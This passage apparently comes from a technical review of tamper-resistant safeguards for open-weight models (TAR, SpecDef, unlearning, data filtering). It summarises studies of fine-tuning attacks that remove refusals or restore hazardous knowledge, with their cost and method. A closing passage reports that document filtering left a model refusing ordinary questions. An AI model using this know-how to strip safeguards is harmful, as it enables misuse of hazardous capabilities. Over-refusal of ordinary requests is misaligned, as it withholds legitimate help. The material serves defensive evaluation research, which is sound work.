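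The method also needed a different loss. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, grows as the model gets more wrong, which helps when training a model to be right but makes training unstable when the aim is to make it wrong. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that answer's score has a size of 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.01 under the replacement. Training with the replacement therefore stabilizes once the model is bad enough.

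The paper's main experiment used a classifier trained on ten kinds of photograph (ImageNette) and protected against adaptation to CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy when the attacker trained all the weights.

| Starting point | Own task before the attack (%) | CIFAR-10 after 1 epoch (%) | After 5 epochs (%) | After 20 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 49.1 | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Unprotected model | 99.6 | 42.8 | 78.5 | 84.8 |
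| Non-transferable learning | 90.2 | 11.7 | 72.5 | 84.4 |
| SOPHON | 96.2 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 15.2 |

In non-transferable learning, an earlier method, the developer trains the model to do badly on a chosen kind of data but doesn't simulate anyone fine-tuning it. This delayed the attacker by only a few epochs (passes over the training data). When the attacker also replaced the last layer with a new one, accuracy reached 86.7%, slightly higher than the unprotected model's.

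SOPHON held out through 5,000 updates. The protected model was still barely better than guessing, so an attacker would have done better to train a new model from scratch. By this test, the recovery ratio is one. The result was similar when the attacker tried to adapt a protected image-generation model to faces. After 20 epochs, the protected model's error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch, though the protected model's error was still falling when the test ended.

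There are two reasons for caution. First, the training recipe looks weak. Good training gets a fresh network close to 80% on CIFAR-10 with far fewer images, so a recipe that reaches only 62.7% is probably not the best one for attacking a protected model either. Deng and colleagues report that SOPHON also withstood five optimisers and various learning rates and batch sizes, which is some reassurance, but these are variations on the attacks it was trained against. Second, the attacker could have started from a public unprotected image model, which is usually better than starting from random weights.

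### TAR and language models

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* applied the method, under the name TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), to language models with billions of parameters. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, and then trains the safeguarded model against simulated fine-tuning. An additional loss term keeps the model's internal activations on harmless text close to what they were before.

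TAR's resistance to fine-tuning depended heavily on the choice of $L_{\text{resist}}$. When the objective was simply to maximise the attacker's error, the model learned to satisfy it by making the error explode for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. On hazardous knowledge, it worked better to reward the model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next words after the attack. By the end of a run of 750 outer steps with this objective, the simulated attacker made little progress at any point in its attack.

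TAR's developers aimed to resist an attacker limited to, for example, 500 fine-tuning steps. They tested it against up to 26 attacks with different data, optimisers and settings, far more testing than in earlier work, and reported much greater resistance than 12 other safeguards at similar general ability. But they added some of the 26 attacks because those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. The final version therefore survives the attacks its developers had thought of, and a new attacker might think of others.

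### What happened on re-testing

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (ICLR 2025). RepNoise trains the model's internal representation of harmful text to resemble random noise. The researchers found that the apparent strength of these defences could depend on details as minor as the random seed, and they recommended that developers limit their claims to precisely defined attackers.

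Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, show how such a mistake can arise. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology at several learning rates and measured how many steps each needed to answer 60% of the relevant WMDP questions correctly. At the lowest rate, the TAR version scored only 31% after 510 steps, so a tester who tried only that rate would have reported resistance to more than 500 steps. At the rate that broke it fastest, it lasted about 66 steps. The unprotected model needed as few as 10, and RepNoise about 30. By the measure used earlier for locked models, TAR multiplied the attacker's fine-tuning by six or seven, not counting the extra runs needed to try several rates.

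*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest re-test. It ran nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight language models, five of them with published defences. Two of the attacks used only harmless data, to measure the damage a well-meaning user might do by accident. Each pair of model and attack got 40 trials to search over settings, for 7,560 runs in all. An automatic grader, StrongREJECT, scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because some attacks produce a model that complies with every request but retains very little knowledge.

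Every model gave way, with the worst attack on each scoring above 0.74. For undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the range was 0.86 to 0.90. TAR did best among the defences, lowering the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR-defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model. That is not far above guessing on a test with up to ten options per question. Hossain and colleagues trace 0.08 of the loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. It is hard to count TAR's lower attack score as resistance, since an attacker could easily find other models that perform this poorly.

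They then rebuilt seven defences themselves and applied each to three models.

- Four of them, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, left the average score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the MMLU-Pro scores of the Llama models to below 0.10, and the attacks still averaged at least 0.70.
- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

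The defences gave some protection against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps on data of which only 2% was harmful, and tuned the defences against it. In this setting, Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and on the base version of Llama-3-8B from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, the same tuned defences scored 0.82 or higher. Some of the original papers addressed such weak attackers, for instance a customer who slips harmful examples into data that a company fine-tunes on. It is a mistake to apply those results to open weights, where the attacker controls everything.

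Forty trials may sound like a lot of work for an attacker. Suppose each trial runs for 500 steps, with 32 texts of 500 tokens per step. That makes 8 million tokens per trial and 320 million for the whole search, or

$$\frac{3.2 \times 10^{8}}{2 \times 10^{12}} = 1.6 \times 10^{-4}$$

of the training of a model that read 2 trillion tokens. At the rate estimated earlier for Olmo 3, a larger model, it would cost about $130. An attacker needs the search only once, and Hossain and colleagues found larger models no harder to attack. In preliminary tests with 30 trials each, models of 32 and 70 billion parameters reached scores of 0.86 to 0.93.

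### Newer defences

Defences published since then have mostly delayed attackers. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested their defence, BECON, on Llama-2-7B against an attacker who trains only on harmful examples. The table gives the share of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

| Defence | 5 epochs (%) | 10 epochs (%) | 20 epochs (%) | 50 epochs (%) | 100 epochs (%) |
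|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.63 | 50.64 | 54.51 | 55.08 | 54.94 |
| RepNoise | 13.02 | 16.31 | 15.74 | 43.35 | 55.79 |
| BECON | 1.00 | 3.43 | 27.47 | 50.21 | 52.50 |

BECON almost completely blocked a ten-epoch attack. After 50 epochs little of that protection was left, and after 100 the three defences were within about three points of one another. Nguyen and colleagues describe BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, which fits these numbers better than their remark that it continues to resist many of the strongest attacks. They don't give results for an unprotected model, so we can't calculate how many times more fine-tuning an attacker needs because of BECON.

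Training for more epochs takes an attacker more compute, but raising the learning rate does not. At five epochs, a higher learning rate raised BECON's score from 1% to 34%, and a further increase raised it to 48%. RepNoise did better than BECON at intermediate learning rates and worse at the lowest and highest. The protected model also lost three to five points on two of four general tests and learned school mathematics slightly less well, scoring 15.97% instead of 18.17%.

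In all of these tests, the attacker fine-tunes the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got around such defences without fine-tuning, raising success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Can anyone prove that fine-tuning will be slow?

Testing can only show that particular attacks failed, so several researchers have looked for guarantees. They start from a classical result about gradient descent, the method of repeatedly changing the weights by a small amount in a direction that reduces the loss.

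Picture the model's error as a landscape over its weights. Near a minimum it curves upwards, perhaps steeply in one direction and gently in another. The Hessian is the matrix that records this curvature. Its largest singular value $\sigma_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its smallest, $\sigma_{\min}$, is the curvature in the gentlest. The condition number is $q = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$. For a bowl-shaped error with its minimum at $w^*$, the distance left after $t$ steps of a suitable fixed size satisfies

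$$\lVert w_t - w^* \rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{q}\right)^{t} \lVert w_0 - w^* \rVert^2$$

If $q$ is 1, the right side is zero after one step. If $q$ is 100, it shrinks by only 1% per step.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as immunised if it raises the condition number of the harmful task well above its value on the raw inputs, doesn't raise that of the original task, and still performs well on the original task. The theory covers an attacker who trains only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. If the inputs have covariance matrix $K$ and the model multiplies them by a matrix $\theta$, the Hessian is $\theta^{\top} K \theta$, up to a constant.

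Two input features are enough for an example. Let the harmful task have $K_H = \text{diag}(1, 1)$, so that both features vary equally, and the original task $K_P = \text{diag}(1, 100)$. On the raw inputs, the condition numbers are 1 and 100. Now let the model multiply the first feature by 10, so that $\theta = \text{diag}(10, 1)$. The Hessians become

$$\theta^{\top} K_H\, \theta = \text{diag}(100, 1), \qquad \theta^{\top} K_P\, \theta = \text{diag}(100, 100)$$

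The harmful task has gone from 1 to 100 and the original task from 100 to 1. This works only because the two datasets differ. If one covariance matrix were a multiple of the other, every $\theta$ would give both tasks the same condition number. (Zheng and colleagues say that no $\theta$ can do both jobs when the main directions of the two datasets line up. That seems too strong, since $K_H = \text{diag}(1, 1.1)$ lines up with $K_P$ and the same $\theta$ still separates them.)

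To illustrate the slowdown, suppose the harmful task's error is $\tfrac12(100\,w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which is lowest at (0, 0), and the attacker starts from (1, 1). Any step size above 0.02 makes $w_1$ overshoot by more each time, so the attacker uses 0.01. The first step takes $w_1$ to zero, but $w_2$ shrinks by only 1% per step and needs about 460 steps to come within 0.01 of its target. Without the protection, both weights would have reached their targets in one step.

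The error falls by 99% in the first step, from 50.5 to 0.49. Only the last 1% is slow to remove, and the attacker may not care about it, so this slowness may not protect the model.

The classical bound can't rule this out, because it is a guarantee for the attacker. It puts a limit on how slow gradient descent can be, and raising $q$ only weakens that guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues make this objection and conclude that a large condition number is necessary for slow training but not sufficient. A developer needs a bound in the other direction. Theirs combine the condition number with the steepness of the error along the attacker's path. A simpler version follows from the bowl shape alone. With step size $\eta$, one step can never reduce the error by more than $\eta$ times the squared gradient, so

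$$L(w_t) \ge L(w_0) - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \lVert \nabla L(w_i) \rVert^2$$

From (1, 1), the squared gradient is 10,001, so with $\eta = 0.01$ the bound allows the error to fall by about 100 in one step, which is more than the total error. From (0, 1), the squared gradient is 1, so the error starts at 0.5 and can fall by at most 0.01 per step. Removing all of it must therefore take at least 50 steps, and 13% still remains after 100.

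A good defence would therefore start the attacker on a plateau, where the slope is small, with a steep wall on either side that forces small steps. Neither feature works well alone. According to Rosati and colleagues, a flat landscape without steep walls lets the attacker take larger steps. In the example, the attacker could use a step size of 1 and finish immediately if the steep direction were removed. BECON is designed to create both features, and its results fit the theory. In a test where a customer mixed 20% harmful examples into 1,000 training examples, 23.94% of answers were harmful without protection, 20.13% with only a raised condition number, 10.40% with only a plateau, and 3.72% with both.

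These bounds are still not guarantees about language models. A language model's error isn't bowl-shaped, and real attackers use random batches, which Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work. The bounds also depend on the slope at every point the attacker passes through, but the developer can flatten only the area around the released weights.

### Does rescaling or a better optimiser help the attacker?

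In the two-weight example, both do. Measuring the first weight in smaller units, with $v = 10\,w_1$, changes the error to $\tfrac12(v^2 + w_2^2)$. Its condition number is 1, and a single step of size 1 reaches the minimum.

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, does something similar automatically by giving each weight its own step size. An idealised version moves every weight 0.01 downhill per step, however steep the slope is. From (1, 1), both weights arrive in 100 steps instead of 460.

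This trick depends on the steep direction lining up with a single weight. Turn the same bowl by 45 degrees and the error is

$$\tfrac12\,(50.5\,a^2 + 99\,ab + 50.5\,b^2)$$

The condition number is still 100, but both weights now have the same curvature, so separate step sizes don't help. Newton's method, which uses the whole Hessian, would still finish in one step. But for a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ different entries, far too many to store. Practical optimisers approximate the Hessian and get part of the advantage of Newton's method.

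The delay also depends on how much a developer can raise the condition number. In tests where the harmful task was recognising car models, Zheng and colleagues raised its condition number about eightfold on a vision transformer and 2.4-fold on ResNet18, a smaller image network. Even if the number of training steps grew in proportion, the delays would be modest. ResNet18 also lost six points of accuracy on its original task, while the vision transformer gained one.

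### A slowdown that works, and the price of undoing it

Rosati and colleagues found a way to raise curvature almost without limit. They proved that the largest singular value of the Hessian is at least

$$\sigma_1(H) \ge \sigma(A)\;\sigma_1(W)\;\sigma(C)\,\cos\theta_1 \cos\theta_2$$

where $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, $A$ and $C$ represent the rest of the calculation on either side of it, and the cosines measure how well their main directions line up. If the cosines aren't close to zero, a developer can make the landscape as steep as desired by enlarging $\sigma_1(W)$. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a factor $\alpha$ and adds layers that cancel the effect on the outputs. It is another function-preserving transformation. Applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds, and test scores hardly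 changed.

SpecDef exploits the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Steep curvature forces training to take tiny steps, and updates below a certain size have no useful effect. With a large enough $\alpha$, every learning rate is either high enough to wreck the model or too low to train it. On Llama-3.1-8B with $\alpha = 10{,}000$, training on hazardous biology wrecked the model within about 20 steps at every rate Rosati and colleagues tried. Three optimisers that take curvature into account also failed to get around the defence, though reliably stopping the best of them, Muon, required $\alpha = 100{,}000$. Too small an $\alpha$ can speed up an attack. On the 20-billion-parameter model, an attack that normally took 580 steps reached its target in about 16 with $\alpha = 1{,}000$, although at least one run also damaged the model.

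SpecDef stops ordinary fine-tuning, even by people who try several optimisers, but Rosati and colleagues themselves proved that it doesn't stop someone who knows how it works. An attacker willing to train a model $k$ times larger can reduce the largest singular value $M$ to $M^{1/k}$. If $M$ is a million, a model three times the size brings it down to 100. Even if the developer keeps multiplying $\alpha$, the size of the model the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of $\alpha$.

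They measured this on a model with 360 million parameters whose refusals an attacker could normally remove in ten steps. SpecDef roughly doubled the model's size.

| Developer's multiplier $\alpha$ | Further increase in model size needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | 10 times |

At the highest setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, so ten steps take 75 seconds.

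The proof applies to every defence that, like SpecDef, tries to raise curvature without limit while leaving the outputs unchanged. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network and its data, enlarging the weight matrices is the only way to do this, so all such defences share SpecDef's weakness. Rosati and colleagues think the other ways of slowing gradient descent are worse. One is to move the weights far from any solution to the harmful task, but pretrained weights usually start close to one. Another is to trap the attacker in a bad local minimum, which is how Deng and colleagues describe SOPHON. Such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and some training methods can escape them. This argument doesn't invalidate SOPHON's measurements, but it makes similar results less likely for much larger models.

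Rosati and colleagues think these methods are more useful when nobody is attacking the model. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens a model's refusals, and a model that resists training would keep users from doing this by accident. SpecDef is imprecise even for that purpose, because it blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind.

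## Does removing knowledge from the weights cost an attacker more than blocking it?

Removing knowledge usually makes recovery harder than blocking it does, mostly because the attacker needs more data. If a capability is only blocked, training on a few hundred examples can bring back facts that the examples don't contain. If the model never learned those facts, the attacker has to find them and train the model on them. The computation is cheap either way. In the largest tests of missing knowledge so far, it cost less than $100 and was less than half a per cent of the computation used for pretraining.

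### Hidden and missing facts

TAR and similar defences start from a model that has already learned what the developer wants to withhold. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it would mean to take a fact out of such a model. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine a second world in which the founding year is 1949 and every text gives that year. A method $U$ removes the fact if it would produce the same weights in both worlds, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

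$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights before removal, $Y$ for the correct answer, and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, no attack on the weights can recover the year, because the weights don't depend on it. Above zero, the fact is at least partly still there, and the method has only hidden it.

Suppose a developer wants to remove 1,000 unrelated facts from a model, each the answer to a four-option question, and an attacker already knows 800 of them. If the facts are gone from the weights, a model retrained on the 800 can only guess at the other 200 and will get about 50 right. If the facts are only hidden, the same training may expose all 1,000, so that the model also answers most of the other 200 correctly.

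### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Developers who want to remove knowledge from a finished model use unlearning, which is further training on two sets of text: a "forget" set that covers the unwanted knowledge and a "retain" set that covers everything else. One of the simplest methods, gradient difference, minimises

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

so the model gets worse at predicting the first set while staying good at the second. A stronger method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random direction.

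Researchers usually check unlearning with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how much knowledge comes back. But if they train on the same facts they test, they can't tell recovery from new learning. Deeb and Roger avoided this by splitting the facts into five parts of 157 questions each. They unlearned all five parts from Llama 3 8B, then retrained it on four (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth. The material included dates of historical events, general exam questions, and hazardous-knowledge questions from which they had removed overlaps.

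The retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This held for RMU, gradient difference, and a third method that trains on wrong answers, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained subjects by no more than 5%. Most of the knowledge had therefore remained in the weights. The 88% slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing already scores 25%. If the original model scored 65%, the retrained one would score about 57%, which is 80% of the original's lead over guessing.

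The attack takes very little computation. At 100 tokens per question, 628 questions are about 63,000 tokens, or one for every 32 million of the 2 trillion pretraining tokens in the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model. Deeb and Roger made six passes over the questions at each of six learning rates, which brings the computation to about a millionth of pretraining.

One objection is that retraining might teach the held-out answers indirectly. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on some invented people improved its answers about others it had never read about, probably because invented biographies follow patterns. Deeb and Roger ran a control with random birthdays. After retraining, a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out fifth, only about six points above guessing.

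Evidence from 2026 also mostly suggests that unlearning leaves knowledge recoverable. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning unlearned models on hazardous biology also restored their knowledge of hazardous cybersecurity. Biology text can hardly teach cybersecurity, so the cybersecurity knowledge must have survived unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest relearning attack on Llama-3.1-8B recovered 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after a variant of RMU. Some of the other unlearned models regained little, but only because unlearning had also ruined their general abilities.

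Some newer methods resist recovery better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's attack to models with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning, and its additional training step, MCU, consistently lowered the accuracy the attack recovered. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports the most favourable result. As the researchers retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics, it correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three at step 200, 8 at step 600 and 9 at step 1,000.

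This could be genuine removal, or the method could hide each topic separately, so that uncovering two doesn't uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger concede that their test can't rule out the second explanation. They saw a similar pattern with the birthdays. When they taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, retraining recovered less than 35% for two of the three methods. They suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is stored less deeply than knowledge from pretraining. If so, unlearning tests on freshly taught facts overstate how well the methods work.

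### Never teaching it in the first place

A developer can avoid the problem by filtering the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous-biology vocabulary, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. In the last stage of training, they applied a less strict version that passed flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check.

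Their attack of 10,000 steps made two passes over a collection of 24,453 relevant documents, or 305 million tokens in all, so the recovery ratio for computation is

$$R_C = \frac{3.05 \times 10^{8}}{5.5 \times 10^{11}} \approx 0.00055$$

or 0.055%. The ratio for data is half that, because the second pass reused the same text. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as more than ten times the resistance of the best defences applied after pretraining.

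Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly broke Circuit Breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous topics. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, because the articles don't contain the specialist facts those models lack.

The 10,000-step figure is less certain. It is the length of the longest attack, and all the reported runs used the same learning rate. TAR had also looked strong under this kind of test. O'Brien and colleagues expect that other attacks could extract more. They also stopped pretraining once the unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so their models are weaker than others of their size, and they tested knowledge only with multiple-choice questions.

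### Does ignorance make a model slow to learn?

Knowledge removed from the weights isn't necessarily harder for an attacker to recover than knowledge that is only blocked. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives a counterexample with a single weight, $a$. The model outputs $ax$, where the input $x$ is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is $x$. At $a = 0$ the output is always zero, so it carries no information about the answer. But the error is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, whose slope at zero is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model then gives the right answer for both inputs.

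The example is correct, but it contains only one thing to learn, which a single training example supplies. To restore 1,000 unrelated facts, an attacker must have all 1,000, though training them in might still be quick. Removing information from the weights therefore guarantees that an attacker needs data containing it, but doesn't guarantee any minimum number of training steps.

The same paper re-tested the models of O'Brien and colleagues in short training runs of 293 updates on WMDP biology questions. Before some runs, the researchers rescaled the attention weights in a way that didn't change the models' outputs.

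| Model | Accuracy on the attacker's training questions (%) | Accuracy on held-out questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5 | 42.7 |

The results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once one accounts for such rescaling. The filtered model did catch up on the training questions, but accuracy there mainly shows how fast a model memorises. On held-out questions, rescaling cut its deficit from about 15 points to 6. With three runs per model and standard deviations of two to five points, it is unclear whether the remaining gap is real. The comparison also uses the faster scaling only for the filtered model, although an attacker could try it on either.

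Some of the held-out accuracy may not reflect knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark, about what the filtered model scored without rescaling. Still, the re-test shows that part of the measured resistance depended on how the developers happened to store the weights.

### Tests at other scales

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with blanking out only the medical tokens. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering.

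Fine-tuning closed these gaps with far less training than the factors suggest. To bring a model back to the unfiltered level on medical text, an attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token filtering. This is the most direct comparison of removing knowledge with blocking it, and it shows that how much more training the attacker needs depends heavily on how thorough the removal is.

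Filtering can also be combined with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table gives the number of medical tokens, in millions, that an attacker needed to reach the unfiltered model's error on medical research papers. They applied RMU to the model trained on document-filtered text.

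| Model size (millions of parameters) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to overcome suppression, 20 times as many as for filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. But these amounts are only 0.010% and 0.0005% of the tokens used to pretrain that model.

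The second figure, a hundred thousand tokens, is suspiciously low. That is roughly the length of one novel, which can't contain everything about medicine that the filter took out. Predicting medical papers must therefore depend largely on learning their style and vocabulary, which a model can do from very little text. Glarou and Jaggi's results support this reading. When they continued the attack to 0.08% of pretraining, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than models with filtering alone. Prediction error on text is a convenient measure for small models, but it probably understates how much training an attacker needs to restore the knowledge.

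They also found a clear case in which knowledge that seemed to have been removed was only hidden. Training methods keep running averages of recent updates, and when suppression and ordinary training shared these averages, the model's error on medical text rose enormously. Nearly all of the extra error vanished within the first few steps of an attack, and the attack took no longer to succeed than it did on a model trained with separate averages. A model's error before an attack is therefore a poor guide to how long the attack will take.

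The largest test outside language comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and some developers already withhold viral proteins from their training data. An earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), warned that fine-tuning might restore the missing knowledge. To measure how much effort that takes, Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, each on about 315 billion tokens.

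Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences brought the 3-billion-parameter model back to the unfiltered level after between $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ and $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, at a cost of $47 to $79. By the $6ND$ rule, pretraining took $5.7 \times 10^{21}$, so

$$R_C \approx 0.0025 \text{ to } 0.0042$$

At 150 million parameters, the same calculation gives 0.001 to 0.0016. Recovery therefore took a larger share of pretraining in the bigger model, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the share shrank as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues explain that larger models learn faster from each example, but filtering leaves them further behind. They trained each model only once, so the trend needs confirming.

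| Model and defence | Attacker's tokens | Share of pretraining (%) | What counted as recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-billion-parameter language model, filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005 | Error on medical papers |
| The same, with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.010 | Error on medical papers |
| 6.9-billion-parameter language model, filtering | Up to 305 million | 0.055 | Multiple-choice questions |
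| 3-billion-parameter protein model, filtering | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25 to 0.42 | Error on viral proteins |

Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million to train. If the highest share in the table applied to it, recovery would cost about $11,500, but nobody has tested filtering at that scale.

### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Filtering has to happen before pretraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get the same result afterwards. They first tested whether it would be enough to make a model behave as if it had never learned the material. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model picked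 it up much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialised model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

Distillation doesn't copy hidden capabilities. This is a drawback for an attacker, but a defender can use it. Unlearning a capability only hides it, so a developer can then distil the unlearned model into a new network, which never receives the hidden capability.

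Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the copy from

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give $0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.06 \times 0.20 = 0.212$. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the copy then needs longer distillation to regain its useful abilities.

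At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation as that retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These results come from models of about 100 million parameters that learned languages or arithmetic. UNDO also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge on Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion parameters, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this trade-off in UNDO to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

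### What the defender pays

The defender uses more computation than the attacker under every one of these methods. The classifier of O'Brien and colleagues used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, about 15 times what their attack used. Their full filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one run of the attack at about $50. Suppression during pretraining adds one step in 50, or roughly 2% of training computation if the steps are equal in size, and the attack that undoes it uses 0.010%.

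UNDO takes far more computation than filtering. If a copy made with UNDO resisted attack for as long as the models of O'Brien and colleagues, the defender would use more than 1,000 times as much computation as the attacker. A developer who hasn't started pretraining would do much better to filter the training data. UNDO makes more sense for a model that already exists, or for a developer who already plans to distil a smaller version and only needs to add unlearning first.

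Filtering helps the defender because the attacker then needs data, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest might cost tens of thousands of dollars for a hazardous subject. For viral proteins the data costs almost nothing, because most of the sequences are in public databases. The same filter can therefore hinder an attacker much more in some fields than in others.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

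An attacker may be able to supply missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such passages by itself.

They reply that someone who can search for the information could also read it without the model. That is fair for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model would have to connect many documents. Circuit Breaking complements filtering because it stopped models from using hazardous passages in the prompt. But every combination of defences failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model before supplying the passage.

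Filtering also does little to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A model needs only ordinary words to be abusive, unlike a technical protocol, which depends on details that appear in few documents.

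### What else the filter removes

Filtering seems to leave general ability intact. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss outside the filtered subject, and Maiwald and colleagues found almost no change in how well their models predicted non-viral proteins. The damage is mostly in neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the error on biology questions by 0.44 and on general questions by only 0.03. Adding suppression brought these increases to 0.59 and 0.16.

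More precise removal does less damage to related knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that blanking out single tokens harmed biology less than dropping whole documents, for the same loss of medical ability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead trains the model so that unwanted knowledge collects in a set of weights that the developer can delete. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this method preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than filtering did and was less affected by mislabelled articles.

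A model that knows nothing about a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it, but how well it learns may depend on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.
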